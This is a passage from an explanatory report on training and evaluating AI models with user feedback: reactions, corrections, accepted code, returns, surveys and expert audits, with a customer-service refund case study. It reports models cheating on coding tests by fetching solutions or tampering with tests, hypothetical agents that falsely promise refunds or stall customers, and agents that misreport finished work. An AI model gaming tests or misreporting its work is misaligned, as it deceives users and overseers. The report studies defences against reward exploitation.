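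Models can also pass coding tests by cheating. In the Qwen Team's experiments, some models searched for the published solution or tampered with the tests. Attempts that retrieved a solution passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall. After the team filtered out badly specified tasks and monitored how the model worked, the share of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share solved honestly rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

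### Purchases, surveys and audits

A purchase shows that a recommendation was persuasive. A return usually comes after the buyer has seen the product, so it is better evidence of whether the recommendation was good. But some disappointed buyers miss the return deadline or decide that a cheap item isn't worth posting back. A model trained on returns could learn to favour cheap goods, or goods whose faults appear after the deadline.

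A follow-up survey can reach people after the outcome is known. The answers are too few and arrive too slowly for most training, but they are useful for measurement if the survey goes to a random sample of users. Random sampling also means the model can't single out the surveyed users to please, though it could still learn to please everyone.

Experts can inspect what the user never saw, such as the airline's database or the files an agent left unopened. If they judge every conversation in a random sample, their ratings also cover users who gave no feedback. An audit of 400 conversations can estimate a success rate of around 50% to within about 5 points, but it is much less useful for rare harms, which it can easily miss. The Qwen Team describes expert review as faithful and robust but impossible to scale.

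The table gives a verdict on each channel. "Tested" means a published experiment or a real product provides direct evidence, and "inferred" means the verdict is based on the answers to the four questions.

| Channel | Reward | Filter | Measurement | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs and hearts | No, except at very low weight (tested) | Between replies to the same message (inferred) | Of liking, not correctness (tested) | Jokes, tone, small talk |
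| Side-by-side choices | For style only (inferred) | For style only (inferred) | Of preference (inferred) | Short replies that users read in full |
| Written corrections | Yes, for faults users can see (tested) | To rewrite replies, not just delete them (tested) | To find faults, not count them (inferred) | Format, missed requirements, visible errors |
| Regenerating | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | As a reason to look closer (inferred) | Nothing on its own |
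| Editing | No (inferred) | Yes, using the edited version (tested for code) | Beside other measures (inferred) | Code, letters and other work that matters to the user |
| Continuing or returning | No (tested) | Weakly (inferred) | Of use, not benefit (tested) | Entertainment |
| Accepted code | Yes, with close monitoring (tested by companies) | After further checks (inferred) | Beside other measures (tested) | Short suggestions that programmers read |
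| Code that survives review and tests | Yes, with safeguards against cheating (tested for tests) | Yes (inferred) | Yes, but slowly (inferred) | Faults that reviewers or tests can catch |
| Purchases and returns | Returns as a penalty, never sales alone (inferred) | Goods the buyer keeps (inferred) | Returns, beside surveys (inferred) | Goods whose faults appear quickly |
| Follow-up surveys | No (inferred) | To check a small sample (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Advice, bookings, purchases |
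| Expert audit | To correct other labels (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes, except for rare harms (inferred) | Tax, medicine, agents' hidden work |

### A customer-service agent

Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation that Fin resolves, so its revenue depends on how it interprets customers' reactions. It counts both assumed resolutions and "confirmed" ones, in which the customer states that the answer helped, but even the confirmed ones can be wrong. One customer answered "Ok" to Fin's question about whether they would like to give more details, and Intercom's system recorded this as praise. Intercom had a stronger model check 5,000 replies, and about 14% of the positive labels did not match that model's labels.

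Intercom wants Fin to learn from every successful resolution. *Announcing Fin Apex* reports that the company's first in-house answering model raised one large customer's resolution rate from 68% to 75%. Intercom says the next version produced 8.6% more confirmed resolutions. The second figure is more informative because customers who stop replying can't inflate it, but neither figure shows how many problems stayed solved.

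A shop has other signals besides thanks, and they can conflict. Imagine that 1,000 customers ask an agent for a refund and 600 are entitled to one. Half of the customers who hear good news thank the agent, as do a tenth of those it refuses. Later, 60% of the customers whose promised refund never arrives reopen their tickets, as do 20% of those it refused. Three possible agents would then produce these results:

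| Agent | Thanks | Reopened tickets | Refunds paid | Cases handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the refund policy | 340 | 80 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Refunds everybody | 500 | 0 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Promises everybody a refund and pays nobody | 500 | 600 | 0 | 0 |

The agent that follows the policy gets the fewest thanks. Scoring agents by reopened tickets favours the one that gives money to everybody, while counting refunds as a cost favours the one that lies.

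The shop could combine two signals, with a penalty of 2 for each reopened ticket and 1 for each refund. The agent that follows the policy would then have the lowest total penalty, at 760, compared with 1,000 for the generous agent and 1,200 for the lying agent. But a fourth agent might keep asking for another photograph of the damage until customers gave up. If it paid no refunds and only 50 customers reopened their tickets, its total penalty would be 100.

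The four questions reveal a problem with each signal. Customers say thanks before the money arrives, and an agent can earn thanks with a false promise or a refund that breaks the rules, as Kongsilp's airline simulation suggested. Customers who reopen a ticket already know the outcome, but reopened tickets leave out those who give up or phone instead. According to a forum post, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), Intercom cancels the charge when a customer reopens a conversation but misses a customer who emails separately a few days later. Refunds depend partly on the agent's own decisions, so counting them is a poor way to measure quality without a record of who was entitled to one.

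The shop would do better to base the reward on its own records, which can show whether the customer was entitled to a refund and whether the money arrived. It could use reopened tickets, matched with later emails and calls, to choose conversations to inspect, and customers' thanks to help monitor the agent's tone.

Support staff are another source of feedback. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how staff at Airbnb compare suggested replies, record whether they used them and why, and point out missing information. The company says this cut the time between retraining rounds from months to weeks and raised helpfulness by 8.4% in a trial. Staff can check a reply against company policy, but they judge it before knowing whether it solves the customer's problem.

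### Making a channel kinder

Developers can improve a feedback channel by showing users the outcome. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a language model played users of different ages and backgrounds who asked agents to do tasks such as ordering food or sending an email on copies of real websites. Of 800 attempts that the benchmark scored as failures, the simulated users judged 56% to be successful before seeing what had changed on the site, and 27% afterward.

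If an agent succeeds half of the time and users recognise 90% of its successes whether or not they see the outcome, showing them the outcome would raise the share of "done" verdicts that are correct from 62% to 77%. The real improvement is uncertain because the users were simulated. Some of the failures also weren't mistakes, because the user had asked the agent to stop for approval before the final step and the benchmark still expected it to finish. Excluding those cases, simulated users were more satisfied when the agent misreported its work, at 3.47 out of 5 compared with 3.13. This is another reason to take the evidence directly from the website or database.

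Some outcomes take longer to appear, so the developer also has to ask later. A travel assistant could ask a random sample of guests about their hotel after they check out, when they know whether the room was quiet.

Developers also need to check the rule that converts reactions into rewards. Cursor's experience shows that they should count failed and broken attempts and watch for sudden changes in what the model avoids doing. Han and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, counting hearts only when a reply's helpfulness score is high enough, so that a cheerful farewell can't make up for a poor answer.

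A developer also needs a held-out measure, which is never used to compute the reward or choose training examples. For a coding assistant, this could be an expert audit for security flaws. For the refund agent, it could be a monthly check of randomly chosen cases against bank records. If the reward rises while the held-out measure falls, the model has probably learned to exploit the reward.

Even a held-out measure becomes less reliable when a developer uses it to choose among many versions. Suppose 20 versions are equally good and a survey measures each with a standard error of 1 point. On average, the highest-scoring version will look about 1.9 points better than it is. A second survey of different users would reveal most of this error.

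### Where the three views still disagree

People who favour learning directly from users would probably give written corrections and accepted code a larger role than the table does. The Qwen Team calls users the most faithful verifiers, and its model got worse when rejected work was merely left out of training, which counts against using reactions only as a filter. Supporters of direct learning would also make the same objection to expert auditors that they make to annotators, that they judge other people's requests by their own standards.

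Critics of rewarding approval would question even qualified trust in accepted code as feedback. A programmer may overlook a security flaw, and a model that has learned to work out what programmers reward might also work out what users reward when they can't check its work. Cursor's published results don't address this possibility.

On the middle view, GitHub's approach looks safer than Cursor's. GitHub rewarded code for being valid, relevant and helpful, and used programmers' reactions to decide which versions to release. Both companies report gains, but on different products and measures. A fair test would train two copies of the same model, one on users' reactions and one on controlled judgments, and have experts look for faults that users missed.

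Such a test would resolve less of the disagreement about companion chatbots, because the three views also differ on what counts as a good result. If an adult knows that a chatbot flatters her and still prefers it, a supporter of direct learning may see no error to correct, while a critic may still call the outcome harmful if she loses touch with her friends.
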